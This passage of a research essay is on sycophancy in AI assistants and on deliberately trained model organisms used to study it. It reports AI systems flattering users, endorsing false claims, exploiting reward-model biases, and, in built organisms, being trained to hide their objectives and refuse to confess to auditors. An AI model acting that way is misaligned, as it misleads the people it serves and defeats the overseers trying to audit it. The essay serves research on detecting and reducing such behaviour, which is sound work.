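# What a Deliberately Built Sycophantic Model Must Reproduce to Tell Us About Deployed Assistants

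## Sycophancy and how researchers build models that show it

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or restraint. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether antibiotics will clear up a cold, and it correctly answers that they won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The user replies, "I'm fairly sure they worked for me last winter," and the assistant says that this is a good point and antibiotics may well help. This second answer is sycophantic because the user's reply doesn't change the facts about colds. Changing the answer would have been reasonable if the user had mentioned that a doctor had diagnosed a bacterial sinus infection.

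Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) takes from Sharma and colleagues, covers answers that match a user's beliefs instead of the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a definition narrow enough to compute, which is how often a model endorses a false position held by the user in the prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, defines sycophancy more broadly as telling people what they want to hear when something else would be truer or more useful to them. This definition also covers flattery and bad advice, which matters because many conversations contain no checkable facts. For example, when a user describes a quarrel with a partner, the assistant hears only one side, so declaring the partner wrong is sycophantic even if the verdict happens to be right.

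Deployed assistants, the chat models that developers offer to users, do show sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was noticeably more sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Sycophancy is usually less dramatic than this. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

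### Sycophancy towards users and reward-model sycophancy

Sycophancy probably comes partly from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose. The reward model then scores answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. If these people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher.

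Shapira and colleagues work out what happens next. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this stage, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score, and $\beta$ the strength with which training pushes towards high scores. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the model ends up at

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

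Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, a gentle push makes agreement more common. If correcting answers score higher, the same push makes agreement rarer. (Under a strong push averages are no longer enough, since a handful of agreeing answers with extreme scores can dominate.)

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models gave agreeing answers higher scores than correcting ones. They took questions to which they had added a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models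 favoured agreement and fell on the others, which were the majority.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result with a stricter test. It examined five reward models and, for each, kept only the questions on which the model gave the right answer the top score when the user had suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the rate of agreement with it ranged from about 24% for the best reward model to 63% for the worst. All five also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, even when the answer was wrong and doubt was warranted. Scores shifted with an answer's position in a list. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had overcorrected and penalised them.

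Agreement scores well on many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, so an assistant can develop a habit of agreeing with everybody without knowing that reward models exist. Reward-model sycophancy, by contrast, means doing whatever the model believes reward models score highly, even where users would not want it. A model with that disposition and accurate beliefs about reward models would often agree and flatter too, so reward-model sycophancy may contribute to sycophancy towards users. It can also produce behavior that flatters nobody. For example, a model which believes that reward models give extra credit for chocolate will put chocolate in a French onion soup.

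### Model organisms and the ways to train them

In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can study it. The phrase became common with the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Biologists similarly study disease in mice and flies because they can control what happens to the animals. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared the approach to mouse studies, in which researchers build an example of the disease in the lab and then try to understand it. A constructed sycophant is a model organism trained to show a form of sycophancy.

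When investigators audit a model, they try to discover what undesired behaviour it has. If they find none in a deployed assistant, no one can tell whether they missed something. The makers of a model organism can check the investigators' findings because they know what behaviour they built into it.

Researchers nearly always begin with an ordinary chat model, the starting model, and train it a little further. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, set the two usual training objectives side by side. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example texts and raises the probability of each, so that the model learns to imitate them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

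$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO, $\tau$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Whatever the two answers have in common gets pushed up and down at once and more or less cancels, so the model learns mainly from the contrast between them.

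Researchers also choose what kind of text to train on. In transcript distillation, they use generated conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they use generated articles, reports and similar texts that describe the behaviour and need not include examples of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (to earn a high score in ways its designers did not intend) without demonstrating it, and found that training on them could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that synthetic document fine-tuning often, but not always, gives a model genuine belief in the facts the documents assert. The method is also used for purposes other than building model organisms.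 In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the written specification of how they should behave, in order to make them behave better.

All of these methods add the behaviour after the starting model is complete. Integrated training instead mixes the data for the behaviour into the model's original post-training, the stage that makes it an assistant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with a small version of OLMo 2, a model whose makers have published all its training data. They reran its DPO stage on altered data, trying to approximate data that had favoured the behaviour from the start. For instance, to make one model favour Italian food, they rewrote part of the existing data. Integrated training remains rare because it is expensive and requires a developer's full training recipe.

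However a model organism is built, its behaviour usually has a trigger, a feature of the prompt or context that sets it off. Wang and colleagues measure success by how often the organism shows the behaviour on prompts containing the trigger, which we can call the target rate. They also test it on prompts without the trigger, because a model meant to praise only its user's poems may have learned to praise every poem.

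### The replicated auditing-game model

In 2025, four teams of people competed in an auditing game, each investigating a model with a hidden objective, reward-model sycophancy. That December, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and released the new model and its training data.

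Training began with synthetic document fine-tuning. The documents describe 52 fictional biases of reward models and attribute them to a fictional Oxford study. This step is meant to imitate extra pretraining, the phase in which a model learns facts about the world from ordinary prose, so the documents are not in chat format.

The researchers then trained the model to act on those facts. They sampled six answers to each of a large set of everyday prompts. For four of the answers, they told the model that it was undergoing RLHF and should maximise the reward model's score; for the other two, they left this instruction out. A language-model classifier counted the biases that were both applicable to each answer and applied in it, and this count was the reward. The researchers used the two highest-scoring answers as the preferred members of DPO pairs and the two lowest-scoring as the rejected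 ones, so that the model would learn to apply the biases without the instruction.

The researchers trained on 46 of the 52 biases at this stage and held out 5, discarding any example in which one of the 5 was applicable or had been applied. The remaining bias is presumably the supposed one against answers that admit to flaws in RLHF, which has its own part in the final stage. A last round of DPO then taught the model not to disclose its objective.

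To test the result, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each of ten biases, the 5 held-out biases and 5 of the 46 in the training data, choosing questions to which the bias would plainly apply. DPO raised the rate of exploitation for both groups. SFT on only the high-scoring answers also raised the rate for biases in the training data, but it lowered the rate for held-out biases below its level after training on the documents alone.

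Their tentative explanation is that the filter may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias was applicable but the answer did not apply it. SFT trains the model to imitate the whole answer, so these examples teach it to leave that bias alone. In a DPO pair, both answers probably omit the bias, so the omission cancels out. The model learns instead from the contrast between an answer full of exploited biases and one with hardly any, which teaches something closer to "exploit whatever applies".

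It is less clear how general that lesson was. The documents had described the held-out biases too, so the model may have learned only to act on a list it had read. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model a set of news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. If the model had learned to please reward models in general, it should have adopted the preference more readily when the article attributed it to a reward model than to a mathematician or an academic reviewer. The Llama organism showed only a small difference, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In an organism built on Claude Haiku, the gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. There is also some evidence that the Llama organism learned something more general. The researchers found a single internal feature that was active both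 when it exploited quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them, but the same feature also responds to chemistry. It is well established that the model exploits the biases it knows about, but the evidence that it aims to please any reward model is much weaker.

None of the biases the post mentions involves agreeing with the user. The behaviours are odd. For example, the organism tells a user that July has 31.0 days, and when asked to demonstrate its style, it explains photosynthesis and then recommends documentaries. Other biases on the list favour chocolate in recipes, encouragement to vote, a country's population in brackets after its name, and Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. A more worrying one is a supposed penalty on advice to see a doctor.

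Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless call the threat realistic. They argue that exploiting the biases of reward models is a form of reward hacking and a known problem in frontier models, where it contributes to sycophancy towards users. They add that the organism is analogous to an AI with misaligned goals because it has internalised its objective, and that it is a demanding subject for an audit because ordinary questioning fails to expose it. Measurements by Shapira and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues support the premise that reward models have exploitable biases, including one towards agreement, but don't show that any deployed assistant holds beliefs about those biases and acts on them. The real biases, which involve hedging, length, position and agreement, can also arise in almost any answer, whereas many of the invented ones apply only to particular content, such as recipes, sports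 questions or Python code.

### AuditBench

The replication is one model with one elaborate objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 organisms for comparing auditing tools. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and plays PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant from the fictitious Nexus Research.

Two of the 14 behaviours are familiar forms of sycophancy towards users. The Flattery organisms always flatter the user, though in a way that their makers describe as sensible and appropriate. The Defer-To-Users organisms agree with users' mild errors and affirm egregious ones. A third behaviour, Contextual Optimism, is a narrower form of sycophancy in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The other behaviours range from a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests to a growing indignation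 on behalf of inanimate objects.

The team instilled each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they instructed a version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful to act as PRISM-4 with that behaviour. Another model generated 3,000 scenarios, including borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear, and held short conversations designed to elicit it. The researchers added 3,000 conversations on everyday prompts so that the model organism would otherwise behave normally, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on all 6,000. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they had Claude write a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, and expanded this into 40,000 documents for each behaviour.

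Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that organisms trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on 9%. They considered this unrealistic in a stand-in for a model that conceals its faults, so they trained every organism further not to confess, using one of two methods. One was SFT on conversations in which the model does not reveal its behaviour. The other was Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling each and two ways of training against confession give the 56 models. All of them show their behaviour more strongly than Llama did before training. A parallel set uses Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

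A Defer-To-Users organism and a deployed assistant may give the same reply to the same mistaken user, but for different reasons. The organism defers because somebody specified that behaviour in a line or two and generated training data to match. No one at Anthropic wrote conversations to make Claude side with people in their quarrels. Anthropic suspects that the behaviour comes from training Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it hard to stay neutral when a user pushes back and Claude has heard only one side. In Anthropic's data, the rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. AuditBench lists the organism's narrow training among its limitations, because such training may leave a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged diffusely.

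Researchers who study model organisms assume, as Wang and colleagues point out, that the organisms represent deployed models well enough for findings to carry over. No organism will match a deployed model in every respect, and it need not. For someone testing whether an auditing tool can detect a concealed objective at all, a model that adds chocolate to soup recipes may be enough. A developer who wants to stop an assistant from flattering users has reason to want a closer match. It is difficult to say which differences from a deployed assistant matter for each of these uses.

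## Three views on how much resemblance is needed

Researchers hold three broad views on which differences matter. Some want the behaviour to be strong and easy to reproduce, and accept an odd model to get it. Others want a model that is ordinary apart from the behaviour under study. Still others would start from the training that real developers use, and would trust a specially built model only for narrow jobs. Many researchers hold more than one of these views, which differ mainly in emphasis.

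### Severity first

Suppose a developer wants to test whether some extra training stops an assistant from giving way to mistaken users. If the training halved a rate like the 9% that Anthropic reports for personal guidance, the developer would have to judge nearly 500 conversations from before the training and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With an organism that gives way 90% of the time, the developer would need only about 20 of each to detect a halving.

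It is also easier to say what counts as misbehaviour in an organism. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) relies on this. Consistency training teaches a model to answer in the same way across different versions of a conversation, and some researchers hope that it will reduce sycophancy. To find out whether it amplifies or suppresses misbehaviour, the paper uses four kinds of organism, one of them sycophantic. Each comes with a distribution of prompts, $\mathcal{D}$, and an indicator, $M(y)$, which is 1 if the answer $y$ misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher can then compute the rate of misbehaviour of a model $\pi$,

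$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[M(y)\big],$$

before and after the training. For the sycophantic organism, $M$ is 1 when the model confirms a user's wrong answer. It would be much harder to write down $\mathcal{D}$ and $M$ for a deployed assistant that sometimes takes a user's side in a quarrel. As the title states, consistency training can entrench misalignment. It is easy to see how this could happen to a sycophant, since a model that usually gives way can become more consistent by always giving way.

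A bolder claim is that a method that works on an extreme case should also work on milder ones. In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward (2026) calls organisms built for such tests "worst-case" because they are meant to set an upper bound on how hard a problem could be. Ward's examples include the password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use it to test whether they can draw the ability out. Another example is the sleeper agent, which behaves well until a trigger appears and tests whether safety training can remove the hidden behavior. Ward also identifies worst-case organisms in AuditBench.

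If a technique works on the model organism, and the organism is at least as hard for the technique as the real model is, then the technique should work on the real model too. We learn much less from a failure on the organism, because the real model may be easier. A technique that can't remove extreme flattery might still work well enough on ordinary flattery.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* gave an early defence of starting with artificial cases. It describes a trade-off between proving that a failure is possible at all and studying how the failure emerges naturally in a realistic setting. Between these extremes it distinguishes four degrees of realism. The post's own examples mostly concern deception, but for sycophancy the four would look roughly like this:

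- The model can show the behaviour when researchers train or prompt it to. The Defer-To-Users models belong here.
- The behaviour emerges in a training set-up that makes it especially likely. The sycophantic organism in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* fits this description. Its training data contain only conversations in which the user is right and the model says so, and the test is whether the model goes on to confirm wrong answers.
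- The behaviour emerges from normal training, as it did in GPT-4o in April 2025.
- The behaviour emerges even though the developer designed the training to prevent it.

The post recommends starting with an unrealistic setup and gradually reducing the artificial help the model gets in producing the failure. The amount of help still needed is a rough measure of how far away the failure is. This made good sense for deception in 2023, when researchers had almost no strong evidence of the failures that worried them most. Sycophancy is different because the post itself lists it as a failure that researchers had potentially already found in models trained on human feedback, and one that didn't seem especially hard to fix. A deliberately built sycophantic model is useful because it shows the behaviour at a high rate and researchers can be certain it is there, not because they need it to prove that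 assistants can be sycophantic.

Ward had written that "the hope" with worst-case organisms is that they are harder than the real thing. A reader replied that hope is a bad way to think about security, and that an organism can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't. Ward answered that the method requires good reason to believe the organism is harder, not just hope.

This is a fair answer, but whoever builds the organism then has to supply the good reason, which is difficult for sycophancy. More severe behaviour isn't always harder to detect, since a model that flatters everybody is easier to catch than one that does so only now and then. Difficulty also depends on the auditing technique. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, which is a good reason to expect trouble for an auditor who simply asks, but not for one who inspects a model's internal workings.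 Szablewski and colleagues examined the suspicion that training a behaviour in afterwards makes such inspection unrealistically easy. Wang and colleagues summarise that study as finding that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

Some organisms may also be easier to audit than a real deceptive model. In the discussion under Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note, a small independent team described a tool that looks for text to which an organism assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. The top results often reveal the trained behaviour, and sometimes repeat the training data word for word. The team reported that an auditor with this tool identified the hidden behaviours in AuditBench 73% of the time on average, more than with any other tool evaluated so far. A deceptive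 model that nobody had trained on such data wouldn't reveal its behaviour in this way, so the tool's success on organisms doesn't guarantee that it would work on the real model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, runs into the same difficulty with alignment assessments, the tests developers run to find out whether a new model is misaligned. Developers can test whether an assessment would catch a particular model by planting misbehaviour in similar organisms and seeing whether the assessment finds it. Redwood argues that present auditing games don't strongly support claims that it would. Such a test works only if the organisms are similar to the model in question, so even someone who cares only about hard tests can't ignore resemblance.

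*Model Organisms of Misalignment* accepts a related objection as a real risk. Researchers may produce a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one that produces it in practice, so a remedy for the first may fail on the second. The post recommends building organisms in many different ways, as Ward also does. For example, a researcher might first get sycophancy by instructing a model to agree with users, then train the model to do the same without the instruction, and check whether a remedy still works. Similar results across several organisms would be encouraging, although the organisms could all differ from a deployed assistant in the same way.

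### Naturalness first

Arcadia Alignment's note treats an organism as a deliberate sample from the class $C(P)$ of all models that have some property $P$. Researchers draw the sample by choosing a starting model, training data and a training method. They use it to learn about the rest of the class, especially members that don't exist yet. If $P$ is sycophancy towards users, $C(P)$ contains the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, a Claude that gives in when a user pushes back about a relationship, AuditBench's flatterers, and many models that nobody has trained. A sample from one part of this class may be a poor guide to the rest.

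Arcadia describes such samples by three features:

- Severity is how strongly and reliably the organism shows the property in the contexts where it should appear.
- Training realism is whether the property would emerge, and persist, in a development process that somebody might plausibly use.
- Realism of behaviour is whether the finished model still acts like something a developer might release.

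A model can have any one of these without the others. With enough care, researchers could probably use generated transcripts to make a severe sycophant that was otherwise a competent assistant, but no developer would train an assistant that way on purpose. A clumsy round of RLHF could produce sycophancy by a realistic route but leave the model too damaged to release. Arcadia considers behavioural realism easier to check than training realism, since it is largely a matter of benchmark performance. Training realism is harder to judge because outsiders know little about how developers train their models.

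The case for naturalness is that a model trained to imitate thousands of deferential answers may defer for reasons that no deployed assistant has. Arcadia compares an organism made by SFT to a person forced to profess a religion, who is probably quite unlike someone who came to believe in it freely. The difference matters little for counting how often a model defers, but it matters a great deal for learning whether the model doubts its own knowledge, wants approval, or is avoiding an argument. Arcadia would therefore prefer to change a model's motives and let the behaviour follow, for instance by starting the model's reasoning with a statement of what it wants.

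Forcing a behaviour into a model can also damage unrelated parts of the model. When Arcadia tested published model organisms, including AuditBench's, most had less coherent preferences than their starting models and followed instructions less well. Such damage makes sycophancy particularly hard to identify, because a model that agrees that antibiotics cure colds may be deferring to the user or may have become worse at noticing mistakes.

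One critic in the discussion under the note thought "fried" was too strong a word. The critic expected some loss on benchmarks from a model trained to be, for example, poetic or flattering, and saw no harm in it for research on extreme character training. The critic thought that how much this matters depends on what the organism is for, and wanted more natural organisms mainly to make auditing games harder, because a behaviour that keeps surfacing in unrelated conversations makes the auditor's job too easy.

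Arcadia says that a researcher testing a remedy might want a severe organism, to get a conservative estimate of how well the remedy works, while one trying to understand a property might want a natural one. The critic's view partly conflicts with this distinction, because an audit is also a test, and the critic wants naturalness because it makes that test harder. Arcadia partly concedes the point in a footnote, which says that an organism of a scheming AI would be better if it schemed coherently towards a goal it cared about. By the same reasoning, a sycophant that praises a bad business plan but otherwise gives sound financial advice would be harder to audit than one that praises everything.

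Another reader worried that researchers who avoid forcing a behaviour may not get enough of it. A reply suggested sampling the starting model many times and looking for the rare answers that already show the behaviour. This is practical for sycophancy because an ordinary chat model will sometimes defer without special encouragement. Training on those answers would strengthen something the model already does in its own words, whereas transcripts from another model teach it that model's style along with the deference. The resulting sycophancy might well be weaker. Arcadia seems willing to accept that, since it doesn't plan to prioritise organisms that are hard to incriminate or that resist training meant to suppress their behaviour, both of which a severity-first researcher would want.

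Wang and colleagues argue that researchers who build model organisms should optimise them against several criteria at once, and they propose a measure of how natural a model's internal activity is. They are more cautious about written reasoning, which they check afterwards for naturalness but don't train the model to produce in a chosen form. Arcadia warns against treating its own benchmarks as targets. The warning seems right, because a high score is decent evidence that training has left a model intact, but much weaker evidence if someone was aiming for that score.

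Naturalness matters most for the organisms that Ward calls "constructed". (Ward's use of the word is narrower than in "constructed sycophant", which covers any organism trained to be sycophantic.) To make one, researchers try as hard as they can to create the AI they are worried about, by a route that no developer would take, and then study how it behaves. Ward's examples include models trained on false facts so that researchers can see what a model with those beliefs would do. Some readers of Ward's post couldn't see how this differed from the worst-case type, since researchers aim directly at the property in both. They were told that, of the two, only the worst-case organism has to be difficult and only the constructed one has to behave like the real case.

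A single model can therefore belong to both types. One example is the replicated auditing-game organism, with its false beliefs about reward models. How hard its objective is to find matters when researchers use it to test whether auditors can uncover a concealed objective. If they use it to predict how a future assistant would act on its beliefs about reward models, it matters a great deal whether the organism acts on them as that assistant would.

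### Real pipelines first

The third view starts from the worry that a deliberately built sycophantic model may share its sycophancy with a deployed assistant and little else. Biologists have long had this problem with mice that have something resembling a human disease. Mouse cancers often appear in young, healthy animals, whereas human cancers often appear in old people with weakened immune systems. This is one reason why a drug that cures mice may work less well in people.

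A proposal from June 2026 would bring the vocabulary of AI safety into line with this. It would reserve "model organism" for models trained in ways that AI companies use or might use. A model whose training researchers have altered to study the effect would be called an ablation or a knockout. A model that researchers have deliberately given a behaviour, such as those in AuditBench, would be called a trait model or a pathology model. Under this scheme, an ordinary chat model with a well-documented tendency to agree would correspond to a mouse, and a constructed sycophant to a mouse with a disease.

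The appeal to biology doesn't settle what "model organism" should mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports that definitions vary there too, including over which organisms count. In AI safety, Ward, Arcadia and Wang and colleagues still use the term for models with deliberately trained behaviours. The useful part of the proposal is its distinction between an ablation, where a researcher chooses a change in training and finds out what it does, and a trait model, where the researcher chooses the outcome and looks for training that will produce it.

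Only the first procedure can show where sycophancy comes from. To test Anthropic's suspicion that training for empathy makes Claude give way, a developer could train the same model with and without the data that reward empathy, then compare how often each version gives way when a user pushes back. Defer-To-Users organisms can't answer this question, because their makers supplied the cause. Ward classes ablations as "natural" organisms, which are meant to show how failures might plausibly arise from realistic training and to improve understanding of current alignment techniques.

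*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through a real production training pipeline to find when it appears and how much of it comes from training on human preferences rather than from earlier stages. At each stage, the researchers extract and verify a sycophancy direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers. They also use it to measure how strongly each training dataset expresses sycophancy. Earlier work had looked for such patterns only in a single finished model. Applied to a deliberately built sycophant, this method would mostly identify the last training step, where the makers added the behaviour.

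*Structural proxies*, a July 2026 post, reaches a similar position out of concern about much more powerful AI. It notes that researchers often build model organisms by choosing a phenomenon and making a model that exhibits it, and that it's hard to tell how representative the result is. It recommends starting from the process that produces a problem and looking for cases where that process is already at work. Sycophancy is a good candidate because developers who train on ratings optimise for people's approval as a proxy for their interests. The main weakness of this approach, which the post acknowledges, is that it can only be used to study problems that have some continuity with today's.

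*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends that open-ended exploration begin in settings that look useful from several points of view. It leaves constructed organisms off its list of settings, along with toy models and very small language models, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It still accepts projects on organisms if they have a clear safety goal and a task that measures progress towards it. In one of its examples, researchers give an organism a known goal and test whether others who don't know the goal can extract it.

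One reader disagreed about which kind of model makes the better stand-in, arguing that future systems will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, and that an organism can have such features when current models mostly don't. For example, auditors can sometimes expose a secret by writing the first words of a model's answer for it, but this may work only because current models don't expect it. Testing the trick on an organism that knew about it would give a better idea of how long the trick will keep working. In reply, someone who defends the post's claim as their own accepted organisms built to test "a very specific thing" that researchers expect in future models, but doubted that simply exploring an organism would reveal anything useful. The reader largely agreed about exploration, but still thought that work on methods should make more use of organisms.

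The reader's argument is weaker for sycophancy than for scheming. Sycophancy already exists in deployed assistants, so a researcher curious about how it works has little reason to study an imitation first. Reward-model sycophancy is closer to scheming in this respect, because nobody has yet demonstrated it in a deployed assistant.

Models from real pipelines also have drawbacks. Researchers have no known answer to check their findings against, and few people outside the large developers have a full training recipe to alter. An openly documented model, like the one that Szablewski and colleagues retrained, solves only the second problem. A developer who removes one step from the training still has to discover how the model changed.

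### Where the views meet and where they part

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once each researcher says what the model is for. Someone comparing auditing tools needs a model whose flaw is already known to the researcher but hard to find. Someone studying why models defer needs one that defers for realistic reasons, and someone looking for the origin of the habit needs the training process itself. Arcadia pairs severity with testing and naturalness with understanding. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team says it is most excited about work on normal models, but that building model organisms with specific properties can make sense. The 2023 programme treats the artificial and realistic cases as the start and end of one line of research.

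The views do conflict when researchers want one organism to support a conclusion about deployed assistants. Suppose that the developer's new training stops a Defer-To-Users model from deferring. A severity-first researcher will be encouraged, provided there is reason to think that the organism was the harder case. A naturalness-first researcher will want to know whether the model was intact to begin with. A researcher who puts real pipelines first will suspect that the training merely undid the fine-tuning that made the organism, and would leave alone the sycophancy that an assistant acquires in the course of its ordinary training. They would want different experiments next, and they disagree about five things:

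- **Form.** An organism that defers to factual errors may or may not be a fair substitute for an assistant that flatters or takes sides, and an organism that exploits the biases of reward models is further away still.
- **Strength and triggers.** A high target rate and a clean trigger make experiments cheap, but the sycophancy of deployed assistants is occasional and its triggers are vague.
- **Training route.** SFT, DPO, synthetic documents and integrated training may produce the same answers by different means, and a technique that depends on those means may work on one organism and fail on another.
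- **The rest of the model.** Incidental damage may be harmless, or it may account for the result.
- **Transfer.** Somebody eventually has to check whether a finding holds for deployed assistants, and the three views imply different ideas of how much checking is enough.

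## Which forms of sycophancy the built model has to show

A Defer-To-Users organism and the GPT-4o of April 2025 are both sycophantic, but using the first to learn about the second assumes that they behave similarly. How similar they need to be depends on what the organism is meant to represent. It may represent a single habit, such as agreeing with users' factual mistakes, or a whole product with several habits. Most ambitiously, it may represent sycophancy in general, in which case we need to know whether sycophancy is a single phenomenon.

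### What went wrong with GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's account of the update, GPT-4o flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. If a user who was furious with a sister drafted a message cutting off all contact, a model that only flattered would praise the writing. A model with GPT-4o's other habits would agree that the sister deserved it and suggest sending the message.

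No single change seems to have caused this. The update changed how the model used user feedback, memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting answer 1 point above an agreeing one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correcting one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the correcting answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the agreeing answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment, not as the result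 of an experiment that tested the changes separately.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its review before launch. Evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were poor evidence, since a sycophantic model is good at earning approval.

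A sycophantic model built to test a launch review would therefore have to be likeable, and competent enough to pass the usual evaluations. A model that agreed with every false statement would not work, because reviewers would probably notice within minutes.

### When agreement is inappropriate

Agreeing with people is often right, so a list of habits doesn't settle which instances count as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Agreement is inappropriate when an assistant endorses what users claim, want or think of themselves but should have corrected them, added a caveat or held its ground.

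Their grader is a language model. It first labels how well supported the user's claim is: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable, which covers personal experience such as being shouted at by a boss. It then rates the assistant's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The grader flags inappropriate agreement if the claim warrants correction and the reply fails to challenge it. For example, it flags "Yes, that's right" in reply to the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space, but not in reply to the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun.

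The grader also detects implied agreement. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that the science is complex and still debated. The assistant treats a settled question as open to avoid contradicting the user. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples, and an expert panel on about 93% of another 99.

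Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the grader to look for sources of sycophancy in three places, the first being the data developers use to train reward models. In three public datasets of human choices between answers, they computed how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

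Much of this preference was for agreeing with people who were right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap ranged from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This counts against the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. But a model trained on many cases of deserved agreement might still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. The researchers didn't train any models on the data, so they couldn't test this.

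They did train models in their second experiment, which concerned the written rubrics that developers give to automated judges. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised answers that challenge them. For comparison, each value also had a rubric that favoured its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with a method called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage

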